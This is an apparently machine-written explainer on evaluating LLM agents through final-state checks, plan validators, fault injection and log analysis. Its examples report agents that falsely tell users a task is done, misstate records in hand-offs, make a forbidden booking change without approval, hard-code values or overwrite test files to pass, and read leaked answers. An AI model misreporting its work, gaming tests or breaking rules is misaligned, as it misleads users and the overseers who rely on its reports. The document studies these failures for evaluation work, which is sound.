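# Evaluating LLM Agents: Plan Quality, Tool Choice and Recovery from Injected Failures

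## What an agent evaluation measures that an input-output test does not

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. An LLM agent is a model running in a loop where it can call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers build agents to change hotel bookings, pay refunds, repair code or give employees access to internal systems.

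Most agent benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, mainly record whether the agent completed the task. That result matters, but it doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have planned badly, called the wrong tool, or done both well and then mishandled an error. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to end-to-end scores in *Agent Planning Benchmark* because final success mixes the quality of the plan with the tool calls, the stability of the environment and the agent's ability to recover.

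### One turn of the agent loop

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks an airline's agent to move booking 123 to March 7. The model receives a text that contains the airline's rules, a description of each tool and the customer's message. It answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, the call names the booking lookup tool and gives the number 123. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness does. The harness is the software around the model that passes messages, runs tool calls and handles errors. It queries the airline's database and adds the result, a flight to Los Angeles on March 5 with a $200 fare, to the text.

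That completes one turn. The model now reads the longer text and produces its next output, which may be another tool call, a message to the customer or a signal that it has finished. In the example, it quotes a $50 rebooking fee and asks for confirmation. Once the customer agrees, it calls the tool that updates the booking and reports the change. This cycle of reasoning, action and observation comes from a 2023 design called ReAct. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), most agents are still based on it.

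A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result, and the final answer. A plan is a sequence of steps towards the goal, which the model may write out before it acts or along the way. Sun and colleagues distinguish the plan from the tool chain, which is the list of tool calls that would carry it out.

In an input-output test, the evaluator gives the model a fixed input, collects one output and compares it with an answer key. If no answer key is suitable, a second language model, called a model judge, grades the output. Every model gets the same input, and its output changes nothing inside the test. In an agent evaluation, what the agent reads at step five depends on what it did in steps one to four, and a call that updates a booking changes the records that later calls retrieve.

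Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot repair mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps without error is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, that is about 60% over ten steps and 36% over twenty. Albayaydh and colleagues suspect that real agents' success rates fall faster than this, because most agents have little ability to notice and undo an early error. They also cite the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, where the leading models choose single functions well but do much worse on tasks that take several turns.

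### Three things an evaluator can examine

| What the evaluator examines | The question it answers | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer or final state | Did the job get done? | The database shows booking 123 on March 7, with the right fee |
| Trajectory | How did the agent get there, and where did it go wrong? | The agent quoted the true fare and fee, and waited for a yes before it changed anything |
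| Behaviour in an environment the evaluator has changed on purpose | What does the agent do when something breaks? | The update tool returns an error; the agent retries, finds another way or tells the customer |

When an agent changes records, its final answer may not match the final state of those records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field stays empty. A grader who reads only the reply might pass the run, but a final-state check, which compares the records with what the task requires, fails it.

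Changing the environment can reveal behaviour that an undisturbed run may never require. Sun and colleagues replaced the output of an important tool with an error in 300 test cases and offered a substitute tool, then scored the model's next move. In another 400 cases they made the task impossible, so that the right response was to refuse. When they added irrelevant tools to the list, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose, also produces a score that does not simply follow accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for airline customer service lists one agent that solves 21.3% of the tasks and has a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults, and another that solves 58.4% and has 0.95.

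### Two runs that the final result misdescribes

In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then handed the case to a human agent with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run earned full marks because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged. A human agent who trusted the summary would have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

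The opposite case comes from ThinkingBox, a test environment that Microsoft released in 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes it in full. A newly promoted employee at a fictional bank asked for write access to an internal application. The agent searched the access policy, asked for the missing details, confirmed the employee's role and found that he had read-only access. These steps were sensible, but when the agent tried to grant write access, the tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the application. The agent should have revoked the old level, granted the new one and filed a support ticket, but instead it told the employee that it had updated his access.

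A final-state check gives this run the same zero as a run in which the agent looked nothing up, but the two need different fixes. Here the agent's approach was sound up to the failed call, so the developer has to work on how it reacts to errors. Sun and colleagues similarly propose that when plans score well and execution scores badly, the weakness probably lies in execution.

### How often results and conduct come apart

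Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state through a violation of procedure. To count such runs they used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under written company rules. They tested three models on its retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-5 served as the model judge. It read the rules, the expected solution and the whole transcript, and answered six yes-or-no questions:

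- Did the agent's actions follow the rules (policy compliance)?
- Did it state the rules correctly (policy faithfulness)?
- Did it do what it said it had done (execution consistency)?
- Did it report the tools' data correctly (data faithfulness)?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each of the six answers is scored 1 or 0. The stricter score is the benchmark's own mark multiplied by all six, so a single violation turns a success into a zero.

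| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

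On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking by the ordinary measure but loses to it when the checks are added. The checks also lower measured repeatability. GPT-5 passed all four runs on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when every run also had to be clean.

These percentages depend on a model judge that was also one of the models under test. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it on 124, so it raised few false alarms, but this check could not detect violations that the judge missed. The scoring is also severe, since a misquoted baggage rule counts as much as an unauthorised refund. Princeton lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original set as having known faults in their grading or specification. The retail figures do not depend on those tasks and cover a similar range, so faulty airline tasks are unlikely to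 explain the result.

The ThinkingBox study measured how many failed runs look like successes. Its benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every task 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. Every run started from the same records and included a simulated user who gave details only when asked. A program then compared the whole database with the expected one, and any missing or extra change counted as a failure. In 30 tasks, a model judge also answered a narrow question about the final reply.

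The researchers then reviewed 121,680 runs from 12 of the models, of which 79,853 had failed. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had signalled completion without asking a further question, had made at least one call that changes records, and had received no explicit error in its last tool result. Someone checking the log for those signs would have mistaken about two-thirds of the failed runs for completed ones. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports the same figures and also reports that a field held the wrong value in 77.61% of the failures, the agent had made an unrequested change in 43.30%, and a required change was missing in 25.36%.

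Repeated runs also revealed differences in consistency that one run per task would have hidden. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 68 of them on all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 solved 401 at least once and 241 every time. Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft added after the paper, had the highest average success rate at 67.16% and also solved 241 tasks every time.

A check on records can catch a forbidden action if the action leaves a trace in them. In one hotel task, the agent was not allowed to move a $1,450 booking to a different room type without a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change anyway in 15 of 20 runs, and the change showed up in the database. Misleading statements to the user leave no such trace. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the ThinkingBox verdict does not depend on what the agent told the user, so a run that passes could still be what Cao and colleagues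 call a corrupt success.

### The kinds of failure that recur

Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average across models, the agent failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty lookup in 79.9% of them. That share is somewhat inflated because they checked for these errors first, so a run with both an unrecovered error and a wrong record counts only as the former. Still, by this classification, most of the trouble came after the agent had begun to act.

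Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks, and grouped more than sixty named error types into six clusters. The first is errors in the tool call itself, such as inventing a function name or making up a missing detail instead of asking the user. The second is planning errors, typically plans that meet each constraint separately but not all of them together. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips, GPT-4 produced an acceptable full plan 0.6% of the time, although it met single constraints far more often. Later systems reached about 10%, and about 65% when outside programs checked the plan. The third cluster is errors in long runs, where agents lose track of the goal and repeat calls that have already failed. The remaining clusters are poor coordination between several agents, unsafe responses to vague or malicious instructions, and faults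 in the benchmarks themselves.

The narrative review had no pre-registered method, and many of its figures come from models that are now old. Its categories are less dated than its rates. Across these categories, agents that make most individual calls correctly, or satisfy most individual constraints, often fail the whole task, so scores for separate skills cannot replace a test of the whole task.

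### Whether to score the outcome or the process

Some evaluators would go further and score only the outcome. They argue mainly that most tasks have many valid solutions. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four calls in a fixed order: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking, and update the ticket. An agent that opened the ticket first, skipped an unnecessary profile lookup, or repeated a read after a temporary error would fail the test while still serving the guest correctly. Such a score measures whether the agent follows one reference path, a sequence of calls known to solve the task, and penalizes good solutions that the test's author did not foresee. For this reason, Li and colleagues discarded any task whose checks depended on the sequence of calls.

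Outcome checks can be just as narrow. In another run that Cao and colleagues describe, the agent rightly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which the airline's rules allow. The simulated customer accepted, but her message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The benchmark expected an unchanged database, so the agent received full marks by luck and would have scored zero if it had made the booking. ThinkingBox avoids such conflicts by including only tasks with a single correct end state, which excludes work that has several defensible endings.

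An evaluation can also score the process without a reference path. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each call only on whether it could run at that moment: whether the tool exists, the arguments fit, the preconditions hold and the values it refers to are available. Any workable route therefore earns full credit. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark, a GPT-5.4 agent following an unchecked plan reached the right result in 94% of runs, but every call was executable in only 47%, so at least half of its successful runs included a call that could not run. When a second step checked the plan before execution, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. Whether the difference matters depends on the tools, since a failed lookup does little harm but a failed payment may do a great deal.

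Usually, outcomes decide whether a run passes and process scores explain why. Microsoft, for example, checks the records to reach a verdict and uses the transcript to explain it. This works for most process measures, such as the order of lookups or the number of wasted calls, because they don't matter to the customer. It works less well for rules like the manager's approval, because an agent that breaks such a rule has failed at part of the job even if every record is correct. Compliance with these rules should count toward the verdict. Cao and colleagues count it, and Microsoft allows the same exception when a task requires or prohibits a particular action.

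## Building tasks and environments that can be scored

ThinkingBox could fail the agent that never saved the hotel guest's request because its developers had decided in advance what the booking should contain at the end of the task. Most of the work in an agent evaluation is this kind of preparation. Suppose an agent must refund a shop's customer in euros for order 1042 and email her to confirm. To score that task, the evaluator sets the starting conditions, writes a check on the final records, finds the acceptable solutions, confirms that they work and logs every run.

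### Start state, goal, rules and tools

The start state is everything the tools can read before the agent acts. Here it holds the order, a card payment of $120, the customer's email address and an exchange rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar, so the correct refund is €108. If the conversion tool fetched the day's real rate, the correct amount would change between runs. The harness must also restore this state before each run, because leftover data can reveal answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left the reference answers in the processor's memory, where the code under test could read them.

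The agent receives its goal in a message from the customer, and that goal should allow only one correct outcome. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the customer from hidden instructions. If those instructions named no payment method, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time, and the final records would differ too. So they ran an agent on each draft, read the transcript and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked any that the agent rarely or never solved.

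The shop's rules are that refunds go to the original card, each order can be refunded only once, and the email goes out after the refund. An evaluator can build a rule into a tool or leave it to the agent. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for. Rules built into a tool show how an agent reacts to an error, while rules left to the agent show whether it applies the policy unprompted.

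The refund agent has eight tools:

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | order number | customer number, payment number, email address |
| `get_payment` | payment number | the charge: amount and card |
| `get_customer` | customer number | account number |
| `list_transactions` | account number | the charge: amount and card |
| `convert_currency` | the charge | amount in euros |
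| `issue_refund` | the charge, amount in euros | refund number |
| `send_email` | email address, amount in euros, refund number | confirmation |
| `get_order_status` | order number | delivery status |

The last one is a distractor: it looks relevant but returns nothing the task requires.

### Checking the final records

A run of the refund task passes if the database holds exactly one new refund, of €108 to the original card, if the outbox holds one message telling the customer the amount, and if nothing else has changed. The email tool writes to an outbox table instead of sending anything, so a program can inspect the message.

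τ-bench uses the same kind of check. An annotator lists the calls that ought to change the database, and a program compares the agent's final database with the one those calls produce. It also searches the agent's messages for required text. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, r_output is 1 if every required string appears, and each is otherwise 0. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more, and she wants to hear both savings. The agent passes if its only change is the correct return and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

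The agent may look up records in any order and any number of times. Yao and colleagues call a pass necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success, since an agent that processed a return without the customer's confirmation, for example, would also pass.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. A program scores these tasks by testing stated conditions, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases. Such conditions accept every end state that solves the problem, but they can miss side effects. For example, a check that tests only whether a €108 refund exists would pass an agent that also cancelled someone else's order. Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that the check also cover records the agent should not change.

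The latest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, adds a bank whose rules the agent must find among 698 documents and still judges success by the updates to the database. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program can grade 96 of the 97 banking tasks without a model judge.

### Events that must and must not happen

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, also score what happens during the run. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to text a friend while the phone's cellular service is off. The evaluators defined four milestones, events that must occur:

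1. The service setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts correctly, before or after step 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after steps 1 and 2.
4. The message database then holds the right number and roughly the expected text.

A program rates, from 0 to 1, how closely each turn of the run matches each milestone. It tries every pairing of turns with milestones that respects the required order, and keeps the highest average rating. An agent that tries to send a message, gets an error, switches on the service and tries again can still earn full marks.

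Minefields are events that must not occur, and touching one sets the whole score to zero:

score = score_M+ × 1[score_M− = 0]

Here score_M+ is the milestone average, score_M− measures the match with the minefields, and the bracketed term is 1 if there is no match and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one, they withheld the tool that gives the current time, so any call to the tool that subtracts two times had to contain an invented value. GPT-4 made the call and scored zero. In the refund task, the evaluator could withhold `convert_currency` and treat any call to `issue_refund` as a minefield.

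Partial credit is useful for diagnosis but risky for deciding whether a run passed. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. Suppose the refund task had four milestones: the conversion, the refund call, the refund record and the email. An agent that did everything except send the email would score 0.75 and pass.

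### One reference path or every valid path

The obvious solution to the refund task takes five calls, and an evaluator might adopt it as the reference path:

- **Path 1:** `get_order`, `get_payment`, `convert_currency`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`

An agent can also find the charge in the customer's account, which takes six calls:

- **Path 2:** `get_order`, `get_customer`, `list_transactions`, `convert_currency`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`

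An evaluator who checked only against Path 1 would mark the second agent wrong, but the solution set contains both paths. Someone compiling the set by hand may miss some paths, but a program can list them all if the task starts out as a dependency graph. In this graph, each tool call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second uses the first call's output.

The program starts with the order number, the only information the agent has. It finds every tool whose inputs are available, tries one, adds its output to the known information, and repeats until the refund and the email are done. Then it backs up and tries the alternatives. Finally, it discards any sequence that would still work with one call removed. For the eight tools above, this leaves exactly two sequences. Neither includes `get_order_status`, because no other call uses its result.

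The arrows also encode the rules. `send_email` requires the refund number, so it must come after `issue_refund`. Without that requirement, the two calls could swap places, and the program would list four sequences as valid, including two that break the shop's rule about emailing last.

To build the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, assembled each task's graph and listed its valid paths before having a language model write the user's request. A second model then had to reconstruct the dependencies from the request alone, and the researchers discarded the task if the result didn't match the graph. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, likewise used a program to compute valid sequences and dropped any task that had none.

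The list is complete only for the tools and dependencies that the evaluator declared. It also leaves out harmless detours, such as checking the order status, so it can't replace the check on the final records. But it shows whether a plan would have worked and how many calls the agent wasted, and it determines the right response to a fault. If `get_payment` fails permanently, Path 2 still leads to the refund. If `issue_refund` fails permanently, no path is left, and the agent should stop and tell the customer.

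### Confirming that the task can be solved

An impossible task and a very hard one produce the same score, so the evaluator has to confirm that a task can be solved before running any agent on it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues suggest doing this with an automatic solver that carries out a known solution. In the refund example, scripts for both paths should pass, while scripts that do nothing, stop before the email or refund the customer twice should fail.

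Barres and colleagues automated both halves of this test. They wrote small problems with a phone, each with functions that create the problem, solve it and check the result. They combined these problems into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. A program confirmed that each task was solved after all the solution steps and not before.

Hand-written tasks are harder to get right. Sierra's 2026 release corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous wording in the older τ-bench tasks. An Amazon audit had found many of these errors. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark into Japanese in *J-tau* and still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. Some customers, for example, had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent could only match the expected card by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 77.8% on the six airline tasks they repaired,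 compared with 27.8% on the English originals. Translation doesn't explain the rise, because the same model did worse in Japanese on the 41 unmodified tasks, at 85.4% compared with 95.1% in English.

Failed runs are a good place to look for tasks that no correct agent could pass. *SENTINEL* (2026) compared 2,572 failed banking runs with the expected results and found several such tasks. In these, the expected result either depended on a detail that the bank's policy and the customer's instructions left open, or contradicted them.

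### Simulated, sandboxed and live tools

| Type of tool | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: code that imitates a service, with invented data | Limited to the behaviour the evaluator wrote | High: the same call on the same records gives the same result | Slow to build, cheap to run |
| Sandboxed: real software in an isolated container or virtual machine | Real errors and side effects, usually with test data | High if the evaluator freezes every version | Setup and computing for each run |
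| Live: real websites and services | Highest | Low: the owner can change the service at any time | Fees, usage limits and real consequences |

τ-bench and ToolMaze use simulated tools. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept their databases and rules as simple as they could, since every added detail made consistent tasks harder to write. Live services avoid that simplification, but they change. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined. One agent's measured success in that part of the benchmark was 28 percentage points too low as a result.

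Benchmarks also vary widely in cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, paid an average of $13 to run one model through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, and over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which uses real websites. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The gap between the benchmarks reflects how much text the models processed as well as the use of live websites.

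Simulated tools are usually the best choice for injecting faults because they can give every agent the same error at the same point. Live tools are more useful for a small follow-up test of whether the results hold outside the simulation.

In customer service tests, the simulated customer also makes mistakes. Lu and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in about 8% of runs. Barres and colleagues found them in 40% of τ-bench's retail conversations, and critical ones in 12%. In their telephone tasks, where the tools limit what the customer can do, the rates were lower, at 16% and 6%.

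### How tasks give credit for the wrong thing

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, centres on two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a passing result shows the agent succeeded. When they applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, they found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

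τ-bench gave them their clearest example. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse and leave the database as it was. An agent that returns only empty replies also leaves the database as it was. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and on the airline tasks it beat an agent running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work.

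An agent that does nothing costs almost nothing to run, and its score shows how much of a benchmark's credit an agent can get without acting. For an impossible version of the refund task, the check should also require a message explaining the refusal.

Yano and colleagues found a different problem with empty replies in the current τ-bench software. The software treats an empty reply as a technical fault, retries up to three times and then leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed outputs as failures, its score was 28.7%. Kapoor and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a harness may count the run as a wrong answer when a model provider's usage limit cuts off the agent. A harness should exclude a run only if the cause lies outside the agent, and it needs a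 log to establish that.

### What the logs of finished runs contain

Kapoor and colleagues collected logs from 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). For the original study, GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts and answered set questions about each. People who checked samples of the flagged runs agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the question. They did not measure how many problems GPT-5 missed.

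The most serious discovery was that the official τ-bench software included an agent that learned from worked examples taken from the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to exclude the results from their comparison. That left 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks for the failure analysis.

In those transcripts, agents hit an obstacle in the environment in roughly 40% or more of failed tasks. Browsers crashed, files were missing and software packages wouldn't load. The researchers can't tell how many of these agents would otherwise have succeeded, but a score that counts all these failures against the model is misleading. In eight cases, web agents came across the benchmark's answers online, although some didn't use them. Other agents hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests.

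In the logs of the excluded τ-bench runs, some agents also booked flights on the wrong credit card. This error scores zero, the same as declining to act, but it would cost a real customer money. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scores can hide dangerous actions like this, misstate ability and fail to predict real-world usefulness.

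A log has to identify the model precisely, because providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Together AI, a company that hosts models, did this with DeepSeek R1, so runs from before and after the change aren't comparable. For the refund task, the log should record the provider and date, the version of the start state, every message, every call with its arguments and raw result, and any error in the harness. A copy of the database after each call is also worth keeping, because it would show, for example, that an agent had first refunded the customer in dollars and then corrected the record before the final check.

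## Scoring the quality of a plan

Before the refund agent accesses the shop's records, it can write a plan: look up order 1042, find the payment, convert the amount, refund the card and email the customer. An evaluator can grade that plan without running any tools, so a broken tool can't lower the score. The evaluator first has to decide what makes a plan good.

### Six properties of a plan

| Property | What it requires | A refund plan that lacks it |
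|---|---|---|
| Executable | Every step can run when its turn comes | Issues the refund without first converting the amount to euros |
| Sufficient | The steps bring about the main result | Finds the payment and converts the amount, but never issues a refund |
| Within the constraints | No step breaks a rule | Issues two refunds of €54, although the shop allows one per order |
| Complete | The plan covers every part of the request | Refunds the card but leaves out the email |
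| Economical | No step wastes calls or money | Also checks the delivery status |
| Right about feasibility | The agent proposes a plan only if the task can be done | Proposes a refund when no conversion tool exists |

A plan can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, an empty plan breaks no rules and wastes no calls, but it doesn't issue the refund. Sufficiency and completeness overlap, and a strict pass-or-fail score can merge them. Scoring them separately helps a developer distinguish a plan that misses the main goal from one that omits the email.

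### Checking a plan by simulating it

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, offers an exact test for several of these properties. It describes the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it runs, and effects, which are facts it adds or deletes. An action a can run in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

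A plan is valid if every action can run in turn and the last state contains every goal fact. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the possible actions and another for the objects, start state and goal.

A validator is a program that runs this simulation. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, checks its preconditions against the current state, and checks at the end whether the goal has been met. It needs no reference plan, so any valid plan passes.

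In the refund task, the start state holds two facts: the agent knows the order number, and nobody has refunded the order. The goal is that the shop has refunded the order and told the customer. Suppose a model proposes these four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `get_order` | order number | Runs; adds the customer number, payment number and email address |
| 2. `get_payment` | payment number | Runs; adds the charge |
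| 3. `issue_refund` | charge, amount in euros, order not yet refunded | Fails: no amount in euros |
| 4. `send_email` | email address, amount in euros, refund number | Not reached |

The validator rejects the plan at step 3 and reports the missing fact. If the model inserts `convert_currency` after step 2, the amount becomes available, the refund and the email can both run, and the goal holds at the end. The refund also deletes the fact "order not yet refunded", so a second refund would fail its precondition. This is how the validator enforces the shop's limit of one refund per order.

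A validator enforces only the rules someone has encoded. This one would accept a plan to refund €120, because its facts record that an amount exists but not what the amount should be. It also doesn't measure efficiency, which the evaluator can score by dividing the plan's length or cost by that of the shortest or cheapest valid plan. For example, the six-call route through the customer's account scores 6/5 = 1.2. If a search finds no valid plan, the correct response is to refuse.

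### From PlanBench to 2026

In PlanBench (2023), Valmeekam and colleagues applied classical planning tests to language models. According to *SokoBench* (2026), test suites like PlanBench introduced structured evaluations of whether a model could produce a plan and whether the plan was optimal. PlanBench's problems were small. In Blocksworld, where the model restacks blocks into a given arrangement, each problem had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models of that period still failed many of PlanBench's problems.

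Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

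The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that models could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block does. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success. Classical planners still need far less compute, and they do clearly better when the shortest plan is required.

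PlanBench is now easy for some models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench sets. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49% on its own, but 90% to 100% when it translated the problem into PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner. The researchers had GPT-5-mini grade each plan against a reference answer instead of using a validator. This method may reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference, so some of GPT-5.4's failures may be grading errors.

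### Why similarity to a reference misleads

Many agent benchmarks compare a plan with a reference because nobody has written formal preconditions for their tools. A common measure counts the calls that the two have in common:

F1 = 2 × shared calls / (calls in the plan + calls in the reference)

If the five-call Path 1 is the reference for the refund task, the six-call Path 2, which also works, shares four calls with it and scores 8/11, or 0.73. The broken plan above cannot work because it never converts the currency, yet it scores higher, at 8/9, or 0.89, because all four of its calls are in Path 1.

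Comparing each plan with the closest path in the full solution set would raise Path 2's score to 1.0, but the broken plan would still score 0.89. A missing call lowers the similarity score by the same amount whether or not later steps depend on it.

Valid alternatives to the reference are common enough to affect scores. Sun and colleagues sorted 267 correct predictions by hand and found that 54 of them, about a fifth, differed from the reference, so requiring a match would have marked all 54 as failures.

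### How far a run stays executable

Rezaeian and colleagues apply the validator's idea to the calls an agent actually makes. Their program replays a run from the start and stops at the first call that could not run. If the run has T calls, its first-error depth (FED) is the position of that call, or T + 1 if every call could run. Two averages summarise a set of runs:

- The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs in which every call could run.
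- The normalised area (AUC-PEC) is the average of (FED − 1) / T, the fraction of each run that came before its first invalid call.

Suppose the refund agent follows the broken plan, gets an error at the third call, then converts the currency, repeats the refund and sends the email. It makes six calls and scores 2/6, or 0.33. An agent that gave up after the error would score 2/3, or 0.67, even though it never issued the refund. The area is therefore meaningful only when read together with final success.

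The recovery rate (RR) connects the two. Among the runs that contain an invalid call, it is the share that still succeed, so

success rate = TER × s + (1 − TER) × RR

where s is the success rate of runs with no invalid call. When Llama-4 Maverick followed unchecked plans on 200 Berkeley tasks, only 10 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded. The overall success rate was 74%, but 93% of the successes included at least one call that could not run.

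On the Berkeley tasks, checking the plan before execution removed most invalid calls. The results for GPT-5.4 on two other benchmarks are less uniform:

| How the agent worked | ToolSandbox: fully executable | ToolSandbox: successful | τ³-bench: fully executable | τ³-bench: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 74% | 59% | 95% | 43% |
| Wrote a plan, without enforcement | 82% | 61% | 94% | 46% |
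| Received an unchecked plan as a guide | 48% | 69% | 93% | 51% |
| Received a checked plan as a guide | 94% | 63% | 93% | 46% |

In ToolSandbox, the unchecked plan gave the highest success rate and by far the most runs with invalid calls. On τ³-bench's 164 airline and retail tasks, checking the plan made almost no difference. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, a GPT-5.4 checker that could ask for up to five drafts changed the executable share by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per run. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies can make an advance plan out of date, though they didn't test this explanation.

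Prefix executability locates the first mistake without a model judge. It doesn't establish that a call was right, since a refund of the wrong amount can run without error. It also requires tools with explicit preconditions, which many websites and desktop programs lack.

### The Agent Planning Benchmark

For tasks without formal preconditions, Sun and colleagues use a model judge. Their Agent Planning Benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 domains, some with images or video. The tested model writes what it would do without running any tools, and Gemini 3 Pro grades the answer. Another framework, Agent GPA, also uses a model judge for its Plan Quality score.

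| Type of case | Number | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write a strategy and every tool call before seeing any result |
| Step by step | 900 | Read a partly finished run and write the next one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 useless tools added to the list |
| Broken tool | 300 | Respond to an error when a substitute tool is available |
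| Unsolvable | 400 | Refuse |

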